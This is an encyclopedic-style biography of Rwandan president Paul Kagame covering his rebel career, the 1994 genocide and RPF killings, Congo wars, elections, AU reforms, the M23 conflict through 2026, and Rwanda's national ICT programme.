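# Paul Kagame: from rebel commander to a presidency built around technology

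## From refugee to vice president: 1957 to 2000

Paul Kagame (born 23 October 1957) has been president of Rwanda since 2000. In practice he has led the country since July 1994, when the rebel army he commanded won a civil war and ended a genocide. The war left the state in ruins and gave him unusual power to rebuild it. He later staked the country's recovery on computers and the internet, and that choice led him to the debate on artificial intelligence, where he now co-chairs a commission launched by the UN's telecommunication agency.

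### Exile and the Ugandan army

Most Rwandans are Hutu. The Tutsi, the minority that the kings came from, made up 8.4 percent of the population in the 1991 census. Belgium ruled the territory from 1916 and long favoured the Tutsi. In 1959 Hutu activists began killing Tutsi, and more than 100,000 fled to neighbouring countries. A critic writing for ROAPE, the website of the *Review of African Political Economy*, puts the number of Tutsi civilians killed between 1959 and 1962 at 10,000 to 14,000, though émigré circles later spoke of several hundred thousand. Kagame's family, Tutsi from the south, had settled in a refugee camp in Uganda by 1962.

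In 1981 Kagame and his friend Fred Rwigyema were among the founding members of Yoweri Museveni's rebel army in Uganda, which set out to overthrow President Milton Obote. They fought because Obote's government was persecuting Rwandan refugees and because they wanted military experience for a return to Rwanda. Kagame specialised in intelligence. When the rebels took Kampala in 1986, about 500 of their 14,000 soldiers were Rwandans. Museveni became president and made Kagame head of military intelligence. The Canadian scholar Gerald Caplan has called this a remarkable achievement for a foreigner and a refugee, and thinks it unrealistic to suppose that Kagame avoided the uglier side of such work.

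Inside the Ugandan army, the two friends quietly built a network of Rwandan exiles. In 1989, after Ugandan officers complained about refugees in senior posts, Museveni demoted both men, and they sped up their plans to invade Rwanda. They planned to invade with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), which exiles had founded in Uganda in 1987.

### Rebuilding a beaten army

On 1 October 1990 Rwigyema led more than 4,000 fighters across the border. Kagame was taking a course at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. On the second day Rwigyema died of a shot to the head. Kagame's government attributes his death to a stray bullet. The historian Gérard Prunier gave the same account in 1995, but later wrote that one of Rwigyema's own commanders killed him after an argument over tactics. France and Zaire sent troops to help the Rwandan army, and by the end of the month the RPF held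 only a corner of the north-east.

Kagame flew back and took command of fewer than 2,000 troops. He marched them west through Uganda into the Virunga Mountains, where the altitude and rough terrain favoured a small force. There he used money and recruits from Tutsi exiles to reorganise and re-arm. In January 1991 he launched a surprise attack on the northern town of Ruhengeri, held it for a day and withdrew. In the following year of hit-and-run fighting, the RPF gained little territory and little support among Hutu peasants, some 300,000 of whom left the affected areas. It did attract some prominent Hutu and made one of them, Colonel Alexis Kanyarengwe, its chairman, according to *The Rwandan Patriotic Front*, a chapter of *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), Alison Des Forges's investigation of the genocide for Human Rights Watch.

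When a coalition government took office in Kigali in 1992, Kagame announced a ceasefire and opened talks at Arusha in Tanzania. Early in 1993 Hutu extremists began attacking Tutsi on a large scale, and on 8 February the RPF broke the ceasefire and seized a large area of the north. According to Human Rights Watch (1993), its soldiers executed eight officials and killed at least 100 civilians. About 600,000 people fled. The Arusha Accords, signed that August, gave the RPF seats in a transitional government and places in the national army. UNAMIR, a UN peacekeeping force, arrived to oversee the accords, and an RPF battalion moved into the parliament building in Kigali.

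### The genocide and the plane

On 6 April 1994, a missile brought down a plane carrying Rwanda's Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, near Kigali airport. All twelve people on board died, including the president of Burundi. Within a day, army units and Hutu militias, especially the Interahamwe, were killing opposition politicians and then Tutsi in general.

Kagame warned that he would resume the war unless the killing stopped. On 9 April the RPF proposed stopping the killing with a joint force of 300 soldiers each from the RPF, UNAMIR and the Rwandan army. The army refused and UNAMIR did not take part. Within three days RPF leaders had concluded that they could win outright. Their main force advanced south through the weakly defended east and then turned west, while other units tied down government troops in the capital and the north-west. Kigali fell on 4 July and Gisenyi, the last refuge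 of the interim government, on 18 July.

Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. The demographer William Seltzer estimated that at least half a million people were killed in the genocide. In Human Rights Watch's *Numbers*, another chapter of her book, Des Forges subtracted about 150,000 survivors, a figure that rests mainly on Prunier's work, from Seltzer's estimate of 657,000 Tutsi before the genocide. That leaves 507,000 dead, roughly three quarters of all Tutsi. This is best treated as a minimum, because an unknown number of Tutsi had registered as Hutu to escape discrimination. A UN expert's figure of 800,000 covers Rwandans who died of any cause between April and July. The Rwandan government's census listed 934,218 victims with full details, and the claim that more than a million Tutsi died rests on a larger total of "declared" victims. The critic at ROAPE distrusts those official counts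 because the government turned down international offers of a population survey and obstructed the exhumation of mass graves.

No one has yet proven who shot down the plane. The crew was French, and in 1998 their families brought a case in France. In 2006 the investigating judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, accused Kagame and the RPF, and a Spanish judge did the same two years later. The Mail & Guardian reported that witnesses made the same accusation to investigators at the UN tribunal for Rwanda, who put Kagame on a list of possible targets for indictment. The tribunal never charged him. Caplan objects that Bruguière's case relied on people who had broken bitterly with Kagame.

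Bruguière's successors sent experts to Kigali to look for physical evidence. The experts began with 53 possible weapons and ruled out those that were not yet in service, could not be used at night or did not match the damage to the wreck. According to *Expert report casts some new light on crash that sparked genocide* (2012), the Soviet-made SA-16 missile was "highly probable", and two people standing 20 metres apart had fired one each. The magazine Jeune Afrique reported that the experts placed the launch at the army's Kanombe camp or close beside it. The location matters because RPF fighters could have reached Masaka, the rival site, but would have found it very hard to fire from an enemy base. Rwandan officials claimed vindication in the Government of Rwanda's *French Judges Release Report on the Plane Crash* (2012). Their own inquiry, by an Independent Committee of Experts that the prime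 minister had set up by decree, had already pointed to Kanombe. But the journalist François Bonnet pointed out at the time that the French experts had not established who fired the missiles or on whose orders.

French judges dropped the case against Kagame's associates in 2018, and an appeal court upheld their decision in 2020. On 15 February 2022 France's highest court closed the matter, finding that "sufficient charges did not exist against anyone", as quoted by AFP. The ruling concerned the evidence against the accused and did not identify the attackers. The launch site and the roadblocks that witnesses saw going up in Kigali within an hour of the crash point towards Hutu hardliners. Investigators will probably never be certain, because many witnesses died in the genocide and the flight recorder data and several of the airport's records are unavailable to them.

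### Victory, rescue and the killing of civilians

The RPF's advance saved tens of thousands of Tutsi. At Rukara church, soldiers and militiamen were about to make a final assault when the sound of approaching battle drove them off. It is less clear whether Kagame could have saved more. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded UNAMIR, called him a master of psychological warfare, but he and the senior Belgian peacekeeper, Luc Marchal, both thought that the RPF put taking power ahead of stopping the genocide. Des Forges came to a similar view from the campaign itself, in which the RPF sent troops towards Ruhengeri, where they could pin down the enemy but where few Tutsi lived.

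Des Forges's stronger evidence is a statement that two members of the RPF's political bureau wrote on 30 April, as the UN Security Council discussed a larger force to protect civilians. They declared the movement "categorically opposed" to the force and wrote that "the genocide is almost completed." Some 30,000 people were then gathered at sites in Kigali, more than 20,000 at Kabgayi and another 10,000 at Nyarushishi. The RPF opposed the force partly because the outside world had done nothing when the killing began, and its leaders may also have feared that France would use the force to protect the interim government. One member of the bureau later told Human Rights Watch that the leaders believed only a few "pockets" of Tutsi were left. Des Forges did not accept this, since observers abroad knew of the survivors. The RPF's stance made the United States and others still more reluctant to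 back the force, and nobody can calculate how many people died as a result.

RPF soldiers also killed civilians, nearly all of them Hutu. In some places they called people to a meeting, sometimes with a promise of food or salt, and then opened fire. This happened often enough that Rwandans made a bitter pun on the words for going to a meeting and for dying. In other places soldiers picked out individuals because of their reputation or political party, or because someone had denounced them, then questioned and killed them.

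Robert Gersony made the first estimate of the toll. He led a three-person team that the UN refugee agency sent in August 1994 to find ways of bringing refugees home, and he arrived with a high regard for the RPF. After his team had visited 91 sites and held more than 200 individual interviews, he estimated that the RPF had killed between 25,000 and 45,000 people from April to August. UN officials told him not to write a report, and Washington agreed that the findings should be kept quiet. Seth Sendashonga, an RPF member who served as interior minister until 1995, later put the number at about 60,000 up to August 1995. Des Forges settled on a minimum of 25,000 to 30,000 and thought claims of hundreds of thousands less likely. She had only limited data on RPF crimes and could not say how many of the dead had taken part in the genocide.

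Kagame has acknowledged killings, but told the journalist Stephen Kinzer that they were committed by rogue soldiers who had been impossible to control. In September 1994, when a Human Rights Watch researcher brought him evidence of a massacre at Mukingi, he thanked her, said he had known of it only in general terms, and told her that Major Sam Bigabiro was under arrest. In 1998, a military court sentenced Bigabiro to life in prison for a different massacre. A corporal who had killed fifteen people was sentenced to three years.

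Soldiers killed by the same methods in commune after commune, and Gersony thought their army the most disciplined he had met in Africa. Some surely did kill from grief and rage, but that cannot explain the pattern. The killings also fell sharply after foreign governments pressed for an end to them in September, which suggests that commanders could have stopped them sooner. Sendashonga had sent Kagame six memoranda about killings and disappearances, and informants told Des Forges that Kagame knew of the killings in the town of Byumba and did not intervene. This is evidence that he knew of the killings and tolerated them, but it does not show that he ordered them.

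The next large massacre took place in April 1995 at Kibeho, a camp for displaced people. The government was forcing people in the camps to go home because Hutu militias were active there again, and government soldiers opened fire at Kibeho. Australian soldiers serving with UNAMIR witnessed the massacre and estimated at least 4,000 dead, while the government put the toll at 338.

### A vice president in command

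The government that took office on 19 July 1994 resembled the coalition that the Arusha Accords had promised. Pasteur Bizimungu, a Hutu who had run the national electricity company under Habyarimana before joining the RPF, became president, and another Hutu, Faustin Twagiramungu, became prime minister. Kagame became defence minister and vice president, a new post. But the RPF also took the posts that the accords had reserved for Habyarimana's party, which it outlawed, and its fighters became the national army, with Kagame still in command. Human Rights Watch found the courts paralysed and no effective civilian administration or police, so in practice Kagame governed the country as commander of the army.

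The events of August 1995 showed how much power Kagame held as vice president. Prime Minister Twagiramungu and Sendashonga had quarrelled with him over the continuing violence and over the appointment of RPF Tutsi to almost all local posts. Twagiramungu resigned, and the next day Kagame dismissed Sendashonga and three other ministers. Gunmen killed Sendashonga in Nairobi in May 1998. The RPF denied involvement, but many observers did not believe it. When the authorities admitted in 1997 that soldiers had killed 200 to 300 civilians, Human Rights Watch (1997) and the human rights federation FIDH also treated Kagame as the man in charge, telling him it was his duty to order an end to such killings and make sure his soldiers obeyed.

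Kagame's control reached far below the cabinet. Brauman, Smith and Vidal (2000), in *Terror and Impunity in Rwanda*, describe a chain of command running down to about ten thousand "cells" of some 150 families, each with five armed men from a local defence force. All three writers fiercely oppose Kagame and hold him responsible for crimes against humanity, but the hierarchy they describe was largely inherited from Habyarimana's state. Kagame also tried to make the government look less Tutsi by having ethnicity removed from identity cards and bringing Hutu into local posts in the rebellious north-west. In 1998, during that rebellion, the government began its first planning for information and communication technology.

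### The wars in Congo

About two million Hutu had fled abroad in 1994, most of them to Zaire. The defeated army and the militias ran the camps there, re-armed and raided Rwanda. In late 1996 Kagame sent troops into Zaire to support an uprising by Congolese Tutsi and to break up the camps. Hundreds of people died at Mugunga over three days in November, according to the Associated Press article *UN's Congo report could spur genocide trials*. Many of the refugees walked home to Rwanda and others fled west. Rwanda and Uganda then backed a rebel alliance, the AFDL, under Laurent-Désiré Kabila. In May 1997 the AFDL drove out Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, and renamed the country the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

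The gravest charge against Kagame's army concerns its hunt for the refugees who fled west. Kabila's government repeatedly blocked the first UN investigators, as Human Rights Watch (2010) recounts, but they concluded in 1998 that killings by the AFDL and elements of the Rwandan army were crimes against humanity, and that some might be genocide, depending on intent. A second UN inquiry, the "mapping report" of 2010, examined that question further. The United Nations' *Acts of Violence*, the report's part on genocide, states that the attacks seemed systematic and widespread and revealed "damning elements" from which a court could infer an intention to destroy part of the Hutu population. The return home of many refugees from Mugunga counts against such an intention. To a lesser degree, so does the former Rwandan army's frequent use of refugees as human shields, which the same inquiry reports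 in the United Nations' *Most serious violations*.

Rwanda's government angrily denied the charges. The inquiry did not set out to establish individual guilt, so it made no finding against Kagame himself. Congo Research Group's *Thoughts on the UN mapping report* notes that the inquiry also cited Angolan, Burundian, Ugandan, Chadian and Congolese officials for war crimes. The question of genocide is for a court to decide, and no court has ruled on it.

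The alliance with Kabila lasted little more than a year. In July 1998 Kabila dismissed his Rwandan chief of staff, James Kabarebe, and ordered Rwandan troops to leave. Kagame accused Kabila of helping the insurgents who were attacking Rwanda, and backed a new rebel movement. Its forces and the Rwandan army came within 130 kilometres of Kinshasa in twelve days, before Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe intervened on Kabila's side. The war continued until 2003. The International Rescue Committee estimated that between 3 million and 7.6 million people died, many of them from hunger and disease. Fighting in eastern Congo, and accusations of Rwandan involvement, have recurred since.

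Security was a real motive for sending troops into Congo. In 1998 insurgents and soldiers killed thousands of unarmed civilians in Rwanda, probably tens of thousands, according to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Developments*. But security does not explain everything the army did. After destroying the rebel bases near the border, Rwanda sent troops hundreds of miles further into Congo, Human Rights Watch noted, and fought its own ally Uganda over territory and resources. UN experts reported in 2001 that Rwanda's defence ministry had a "Congo Desk" that collected taxes from mining companies and through which diamonds and coltan, an ore used in electronics, reached the world market. Kagame rejected such allegations as politically motivated, but he told the newsletter *Africa Confidential* in 2002 that he would treat solid evidence against Rwandan officers very seriously.

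### The handover of 2000

By 1999 the army had largely defeated the insurgents at home, and Kagame was quarrelling openly with President Bizimungu, whom he accused of corruption and poor management. Bizimungu complained that he had no say over cabinet appointments and that parliament was Kagame's puppet. Joseph Sebarenzi, the speaker of parliament, resigned in January 2000 and fled the country. The prime minister, Pierre-Célestin Rwigema, resigned in February amid accusations of corruption, and Bizimungu resigned in March for what he called personal reasons. Kagame told Kinzer that he learned the "startling news" of Bizimungu's resignation from a friend's phone call. Historians generally believe that Kagame forced him out, and the series of resignations makes Kagame's surprise hard to believe. Bizimungu later went to prison.

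The Supreme Court made Kagame acting president. Under the transitional constitution, unelected ministers and members of parliament chose the next president. The government had extended the transition by four years in 1999. The RPF nominated two candidates, Kagame and its secretary general, Charles Murigande. On 17 April 2000 Kagame won by 81 votes to 3, and five days later he took office as the first Tutsi president since independence.

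## President since 2000: elections, the African Union and Congo

Kagame became president during a transition that was due to end in 2003. He has since won four elections, each with more than 93 percent of the vote. His best-known critics could not stand in most of them. A constitutional change in 2015 allows him to stay in office until 2034.

### The constitution of 2003

As the Arusha Accords required, Kagame set up a commission to draft a permanent constitution. It sent questionnaires across the country and accepted foreign money but no foreign help with the drafting. On 26 May 2003, 93 percent of voters approved the text. The Official Gazette of the Republic of Rwanda published it over Kagame's name as *The Constitution of the Republic of Rwanda* (2003). It provided for a two-chamber parliament and a president elected for a seven-year term, who could "under no circumstances" hold the office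 for more than two terms.

The constitution allowed several parties but forbade them to organise along ethnic or regional lines. The reason for this rule was clear after the genocide, but the rule also gave the authorities broad grounds to close parties. In spring 2003, parliament voted to ban the MDR, the largest party after the RPF, for spreading a "divisive" ideology. Amnesty International called the allegations unfounded and part of a crackdown on the opposition.

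### Four elections

| Year | Kagame's official share | Runner-up | Kept off the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 95.1% | Faustin Twagiramungu, 3.6% | The MDR, as a party |
| 2010 | 93.08% | Jean Damascène Ntawukuriryayo, 5.15% | Victoire Ingabire, Bernard Ntaganda, Frank Habineza |
| 2017 | 98.8% | Philippe Mpayimana, 0.7% | Diane Rwigara |
| 2024 | 99.18% | Frank Habineza, 0.50% | Ingabire, Ntaganda, Rwigara |

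The 2003 election came closest to a real contest. Twagiramungu, the prime minister who had resigned in 1995, returned from exile and ran as an independent because his party, the MDR, no longer existed. Police arrested twelve of his organisers just before polling day. EU observers called the vote an important step towards democracy but reported irregularities and intimidation.

In the 2010 presidential election, Kagame faced three opponents whom Human Rights Watch described as broadly supportive of the RPF. In the weeks before the vote, unknown killers murdered the vice president of the Green Party and a journalist critical of the government. The government denied involvement in either death. Commonwealth observers noted the lack of critical opposition voices. Kagame replied that he saw no problems but that some people chose to see them.

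Habineza's Green Party first appeared on a presidential ballot in 2017, DW reported. The electoral commission disqualified Rwigara, a businesswoman, saying some signatures supporting her candidacy were forged. She denied this. The US State Department said it was disturbed by irregularities during the voting.

In 2024 Kagame faced the same two opponents. He received 8,822,794 votes and his rivals 72,945 between them, according to the National Electoral Commission's *Final Results of Presidential and Legislative Elections* (2024). Turnout was 98.2 percent. In countries where voting is compulsory, such as Australia, it tends to be between 90 and 95 percent, according to DW's *President Kagame reelected with 99%* (2024). Even a very popular leader would be unlikely to get such figures if voters felt free to stay at home or choose someone else. In 2010 some Rwandans told the New York Times that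 they did not feel free to vote against him, and that local officials pressed them to register, donate and attend rallies.

Observers from African regional bodies have generally praised calm, orderly polling days, while human rights groups call the elections neither free nor fair. Both can be right, because the authorities narrow the choice of candidates long before anyone votes. Article 99 of the constitution bars anyone with a final prison sentence of six months or more from running. Ingabire and Ntaganda had such sentences, and in 2024 the courts refused to lift the resulting ban. Opposition parties also need to be registered. Ingabire's first party applied in 2010 and her second in 2019, and neither had received an answer when FIDH published *Unsurprising victory of the the Rwanda Patriotic Front in recent elections*.

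### From two terms to 2034

Under the 2003 constitution, Kagame would have had to leave office in 2017. In 2015, about 3.7 million of roughly six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let him stay. Members of parliament then toured the country to consult the public and found ten people who disagreed. The Green Party was the only registered party to oppose the change, and it lost its case in the Supreme Court. In December, 98.3 percent of voters approved the amended constitution.

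Article 101 of Rwanda's constitution, as revised in 2015, limits presidents to two five-year terms, which is stricter than the old limit (Constitute Project, *Rwanda 2003 (rev. 2015)*, 2015). Article 172 delays this limit by letting the sitting president finish his term in 2017 and creating a single seven-year term before Article 101 applies. Kagame won the seven-year term in 2017. His 2024 victory therefore counts as the first of two five-year terms, and he may run again in 2029 and serve until 2034. By then he would have been president for 34 years and the country's effective leader for 40. The government kept the delay when it revised the constitution again in 2023 (Official Gazette of the Republic of Rwanda, 2023).

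Article 172 does not name Kagame, and on paper any winner in 2017 could have had the seven-year term. But it justifies the extra term by the citizens' petitions and "the progress so far achieved", which can only mean him. The Conversation's *The changes made to Rwanda's constitution are peculiar* makes this point and quotes the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, who objected that provisions for one individual weakened the reform's credibility. According to The New Times' *Revised constitution goes into force*, the government argued that five-year terms matched those of neighbouring states and that one more long term would give current development programmes a firm foundation. That explains why a government might want continuity, but not why the constitution should provide it for one man. Kagame denounced foreign interference and announced on New Year's Eve that he would run.

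### Opponents at home and abroad

Pasteur Bizimungu, Kagame's predecessor as president, founded an opposition party in 2001. The government banned it at once, saying it would revive ethnic division. In 2004 a court sentenced Bizimungu to 15 years in prison for embezzlement and inciting violence. Human rights groups considered the charges political. Kagame pardoned him in 2007.

Victoire Ingabire returned from the Netherlands in January 2010 to run for president. She asked at the genocide memorial in Kigali why it did not also commemorate Hutu victims. Police arrested her that April. Prosecutors accused her of playing down the genocide and of helping to form an armed group with Hutu rebels in Congo, and the Supreme Court eventually set her sentence at 15 years. The government called this an ordinary criminal case. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Rwanda had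 violated her freedom of expression and her right to a defence. Kagame released her in 2018 and warned within days that she could go back to prison. Investigators arrested her again in June 2025, on suspicion of plotting to stir up unrest.

After the 2017 election, Rwigara spent more than a year in jail on charges of forgery and inciting insurrection. Officials said nobody was above the law. The High Court acquitted her in December 2018, but the electoral commission still rejected her candidacy in 2024, citing problems with her paperwork.

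Several critics who left the country were also attacked abroad. In Johannesburg, gunmen wounded Kayumba Nyamwasa, a former army chief, in 2010. A South African court convicted four men of the attack and found that the plot was political and had come from Rwanda. Patrick Karegeya, a former head of foreign intelligence, was strangled in a hotel room in the same city at the end of 2013. Kagame told the Wall Street Journal that Rwanda had not killed Karegeya but that he wished it had, and he warned at a public meeting that traitors would face consequences. These remarks do not prove that he ordered the killing, but they show that he approved of it, and other exiles would have taken them as a warning.

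The government has a stronger case against Paul Rusesabagina, the hotel manager who inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda*. He led a political coalition whose armed wing killed civilians in Rwanda in 2018. But to put him on trial, agents tricked him in 2020 into boarding a plane to Kigali that he thought was going to Burundi. A court sentenced him to 25 years for terrorism, and a presidential order commuted the sentence in 2023, The Hindu reported.

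### Does he need the repression?

Kagame's supporters credit his long rule with stability and with services that reach ordinary people. A 34-year-old mechanic told the Mail & Guardian in 2024 that Kagame wins because he "gives us everything we ask him, such as health insurance." Many Rwandans over 35 remember the genocide as the alternative to his rule. Semafor's *Rwanda’s President Kagame re-elected with 99.18% of vote, full provisional results show* (2024) also suggests that stability may help explain why he has stayed in power.

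Scholars who accept that the government is repressive disagree about whether Kagame needs repression to keep power. Gerald Caplan thinks he does not. If Caplan is right, Kagame could allow real opponents and still win, perhaps with 65 percent instead of 99. The Belgian scholar Filip Reyntjens thinks the RPF would lose power without repression. The movement's core came from Tutsi exiles in Uganda, a small part of a minority, and a free campaign might well focus on ethnicity and on subjects that are now dangerous to raise, such as the RPF's killings in 1994.

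No election has tested either view, and polls are unreliable where people are afraid to answer honestly. The authorities' choice of who may stand somewhat favours Reyntjens's view. In 2024 they allowed two men who had together won about one percent of the vote in 2017, and barred the three people with a following or a famous name. A leader confident of beating Ingabire would gain more from defeating her than from barring her. But the exclusions show what Rwanda's leaders fear rather than how Rwandans would vote, because leaders who came to power amid a genocide and a civil war may overrate every threat.

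### Reforming the African Union

Abroad, Kagame built a reputation as an efficient manager, and in July 2016 the leaders of the African Union (AU) asked him to propose reforms. He delivered a blunt report in January 2017, noting that the AU had passed more than 1,500 resolutions but had no easy way of telling which ones its members had carried out. Foreign donors paid for 97 percent of its programmes, and by December 2016 only 25 member states had paid their full dues for the year. Kagame recommended that the AU concentrate on a few continental matters, such as peace and security and economic integration, hold one full summit a year instead of two, and fund itself.

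The money was to come from a 0.2 percent levy on eligible imports from outside Africa. The leaders had adopted the levy in Kigali in 2016, based on a plan by Donald Kaberuka, a former Rwandan finance minister. Each country would collect the levy, pay its AU dues from it and keep any surplus. Some governments feared that taxing only non-African goods would break world trade rules, and others did not want to tie their budgets to the levy. The AU let them pay their dues in other ways. By the AU's own count, 17 of its 55 members reached some stage of applying the levy.

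Kagame chaired the AU from 28 January 2018 to 10 February 2019, which let him press for his own proposals. The leaders accepted his organisational changes, replacing the mid-year summit with a smaller coordination meeting, cutting the number of commissioners, and merging the departments for political affairs and for peace and security. They also agreed on tougher penalties for members who did not pay their dues. But in November 2018 they refused to let the head of the AU's commission choose the other commissioners, because they would have lost control over those posts. In 2024 the AU handed the unfinished reforms to Kenya's president, William Ruto.

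The best-known achievement of his year as chair was the African Continental Free Trade Area. Negotiators had worked on it since 2015, and 44 countries signed the agreement at a summit in Kigali on 21 March 2018. It came into force in May 2019, and trading under its rules formally began in January 2021, though little trade has used them. At the Kigali summit, 27 countries also signed a protocol on the free movement of people. Six years later, only four countries, including Rwanda, had ratified the protocol, which needs fifteen ratifications to take effect.

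Kagame's last weeks as chair showed how little authority the post carried. In January 2019 he led an AU meeting that expressed serious doubts about Congo's presidential election and asked the country to delay the final results. Congo's constitutional court ignored the request and confirmed Félix Tshisekedi as president. Kagame and Tshisekedi had good relations at first.

### Congo and M23

After the war in Congo ended in 2003, Rwanda kept allies in the country's two eastern Kivu provinces. In 2012 a group of former rebels in the Congolese army mutinied, accusing the government of breaking an agreement of 23 March 2009, and called themselves the March 23 Movement, or M23. UN experts reported that year that Rwanda was arming the group, recruiting for it and directing it through a chain of command that led to the defence minister, James Kabarebe. Kagame denied it. The United States, Britain,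 Germany, the Netherlands and others suspended or delayed aid, which then paid for about 40 percent of Rwanda's budget. M23 held Goma, the largest city in the east, for eleven days that November. A year later Congolese and UN troops defeated it. Rwanda gave M23 no visible help, probably because of the pressure from donors.

M23 took up arms again in 2021. By 2024 the UN experts estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in Congo and said these troops effectively controlled M23's operations. In January 2025, as the rebels closed in on Goma, Congo broke off diplomatic relations with Rwanda. The city fell within days, and Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, followed in February. The experts later reported that, a week before Goma fell, Rwandan officials had said privately that Kagame had decided to take both cities.

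Kagame says that Rwanda is defending itself against the FDLR, a militia in eastern Congo whose founders included men who took part in the genocide, and that Congo shelters it. When CNN asked him in February 2025 whether his troops were in Congo, he said that he did not know, but that Rwanda would do anything to protect itself. The constitution makes him commander-in-chief, so his claim not to know is not believable. His complaint about the militia has more substance, since the UN experts have also documented cooperation between the Congolese army and the FDLR. But a threat from the FDLR could at most explain operations near the border, not why the rebels run Goma and Bukavu or why they have twice advanced on Uvira, which lies on the border with Burundi.

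The United States brokered a peace agreement that the Congolese and Rwandan foreign ministers signed in June 2025. Tshisekedi and Kagame confirmed it in Washington on 4 December, beside President Donald Trump. Both countries promised to stop supporting armed groups and to respect each other's territory, while Qatar mediated separate talks between Congo and M23. The rebels captured Uvira within days of the Washington meeting, then withdrew in January 2026 under international pressure.

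Washington then imposed sanctions on the Rwandan army and four senior commanders on 2 March 2026. In July, the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed M23's political movement and several rebel leaders. The US sanctions had hardly isolated Kagame by mid-October, when he spoke in Kigali at the announcement of a future Formula 1 race in Rwanda. On 28 October, Washington added the defence ministry, which it accused of deploying thousands of troops in the Kivus, and Zigama, a savings society that it said had helped finance support for M23, according to ABC News' *US imposes sanctions on Rwandan defense ministry* (2026).

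*Death Was Everywhere* (De Montjoye, 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, describes mass round-ups under the M23 rebels and two training camps where M23 fighters, backed by Rwandan military personnel, killed and tortured detainees and used forced labour and child soldiers. It calls these abuses war crimes.

Kagame argued at a press conference on 24 August that the sanctions punished Rwanda without addressing the root causes of the conflict, according to allAfrica's *Sanctions Ignore Root Causes of DR Congo Crisis* (2026). His foreign minister, Olivier Nduhungirehe, said that Congo had failed to keep its own commitments and that the United States was increasingly biased. That month, Congo and M23 agreed on a roadmap with a mechanism to monitor ceasefire violations, but they still disagreed about sanctions, detainees and political reform.

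The roadmap did not hold. In October Joseph Kabila, Congo's former president, became leader of the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation. New Vision's *DR Congo armed rebellion advances in eastern offensive* (2026) treats the front as M23 under a new name, while ABC News' *Rebels advance toward key city in eastern Congo, sending residents fleeing* (2026) calls it a coalition that includes M23. Rwanda had fought Kabila's government and his father's until 2003. In early November the front's fighters advanced about 50 kilometres through South Kivu, and on 30 November they took Luvungi, 65 kilometres north of Uvira. At least 6,000 people fled to Burundi.

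On 4 December 2026, a year after the ceremony in Washington, Congo's foreign ministry accused Rwanda of a new offensive in South Kivu. Rwanda still denied backing the rebels. Onesphore Sematumba, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told ABC News (*Congo's rebel violence rages on*, 2026) that the Americans had imposed the agreement on two parties who "weren't truly convinced", and that the sanctions had not brought peace either. Sanctions may be working less well than the aid cuts of 2012 because the rebels now hold far more territory and Rwanda would have more to give up.

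## How information technology became a national programme

On 30 November 1998, while his troops were fighting in Congo, Kagame opened a four-day seminar in Kigali on computers and telecommunications. Still vice president and defence minister, he told participants that knowledge should no longer be "the domain of a few" and that the communications revolution held both opportunities and dangers for Africa (Kagame, 1998, *Seminar on information and communication technology policy for the Government of Rwanda*).

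The UN Economic Commission for Africa, which was behind the seminar, wanted every African country to write a national plan for information and communication technology (ICT), a goal the continent's planning ministers had adopted in 1996. The programme later closely associated with Kagame therefore began as a UN proposal. Rwanda stood out because its leaders took up the proposal early and pursued it for twenty years.

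### Who made the programme

Clement Dzidonu, a professor based in Ghana, wrote the first framework as the commission's consultant. He borrowed ideas from Mauritius, which had studied Singapore. In 1999 Kagame chaired a half-day meeting on the framework with the whole cabinet, the provincial governors, and the heads of parliament and the universities, according to the Economic Commission for Africa's *National Information and Communication Infrastructure (NICI) e-Strategies* (2007). The cabinet adopted a policy in early 2000. Its text is dated February, when Bizimungu was still president.

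As president, Kagame appointed a committee to write the first of four five-year plans, known as the NICI plans, and chaired a yearly review at which ministers had to account for their progress. In his foreword to the policy for 2006 to 2010, he wrote that he was "personally committed to an ICT-led future for Rwanda" and that the country could "leapfrog" into the digital economy with good planning and enough money.

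According to the commission's case study, the programme could not have succeeded so quickly without Kagame. Dzidonu helped write that study, so he was partly judging his own work. The meetings support the narrower claim that Kagame left the design to others and used his authority to make ministers take it seriously.

Kagame also shared authorship of Vision 2020, the wider development programme meant to make Rwanda a middle-income country by 2020. It grew out of discussions that the president's office held in 1998 and 1999, when Bizimungu was president. Donald Kaberuka, then finance minister, signed its foreword.

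### The case for skipping a stage

The Government of Rwanda's *An Integrated ICT-led Socio-Economic Development Policy and Plan for Rwanda* (2001), which reprints the policy of 2000, begins its case for the programme with the country's poverty. About 91 percent of workers farmed, mostly to feed themselves, and land was running short. Coffee and tea brought in most of the export earnings. Industry employed 1.7 percent of workers, and imports and exports had to travel a long, costly route from or to the sea.

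Officials accepted that Rwanda could not abandon farming, but thought even modern farms could not drive rapid growth. The home market was too small to support much industry, so the country had to export. That left services, which a landlocked country can sell electronically. ICT therefore offered "a window of opportunity to leap-frog the key stages of industrialization" and turn a farming country into an exporter of services within twenty years.

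The policy also contains a warning that computers would create new winners and losers among nations, with a gap between them probably larger than the existing one between rich and poor countries. Rwanda would fall further behind if it did not try. This makes the gamble easier to defend, because not trying was also risky, but it does not show that the gamble would succeed.

The planners also believed that scattered computer projects would achieve little, so every ministry had to take part. They wanted Rwanda eventually to produce technology as well as buy it, so the first three plans would concentrate on using ICT and the fourth on making and selling it.

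The workforce was the weak point, because a country that sells services needs educated people as well as reliable power. The government reported in *Rwanda Vision 2020* (Ministry of Finance and Economic Planning, 2000) that 48 percent of Rwandans could not read or write and only 6 percent had electricity. The planners knew this and made training one of the main parts of the first plan, but schools and power lines are slow and expensive to build, and no country can skip them. The goals were also loosely defined. The ICT policy promises a middle-income country by 2020 in one place and a "high income economy" in another.

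### Four plans

The first plan (2001 to 2005) was meant to create the institutions and open the market. It listed 265 actions and would have cost about $500 million, well over a third of what the economy produced in a year. Its clearest results were a telecommunications law in 2001, a regulator and an end to restrictions on competition. Money was the main shortfall. Public bodies were supposed to spend 5 to 10 percent of their budgets on ICT, but some told reviewers they could not. They also struggled to find qualified staff, partly because the genocide had killed or driven out many educated people. Much of the unfinished work passed to the second plan.

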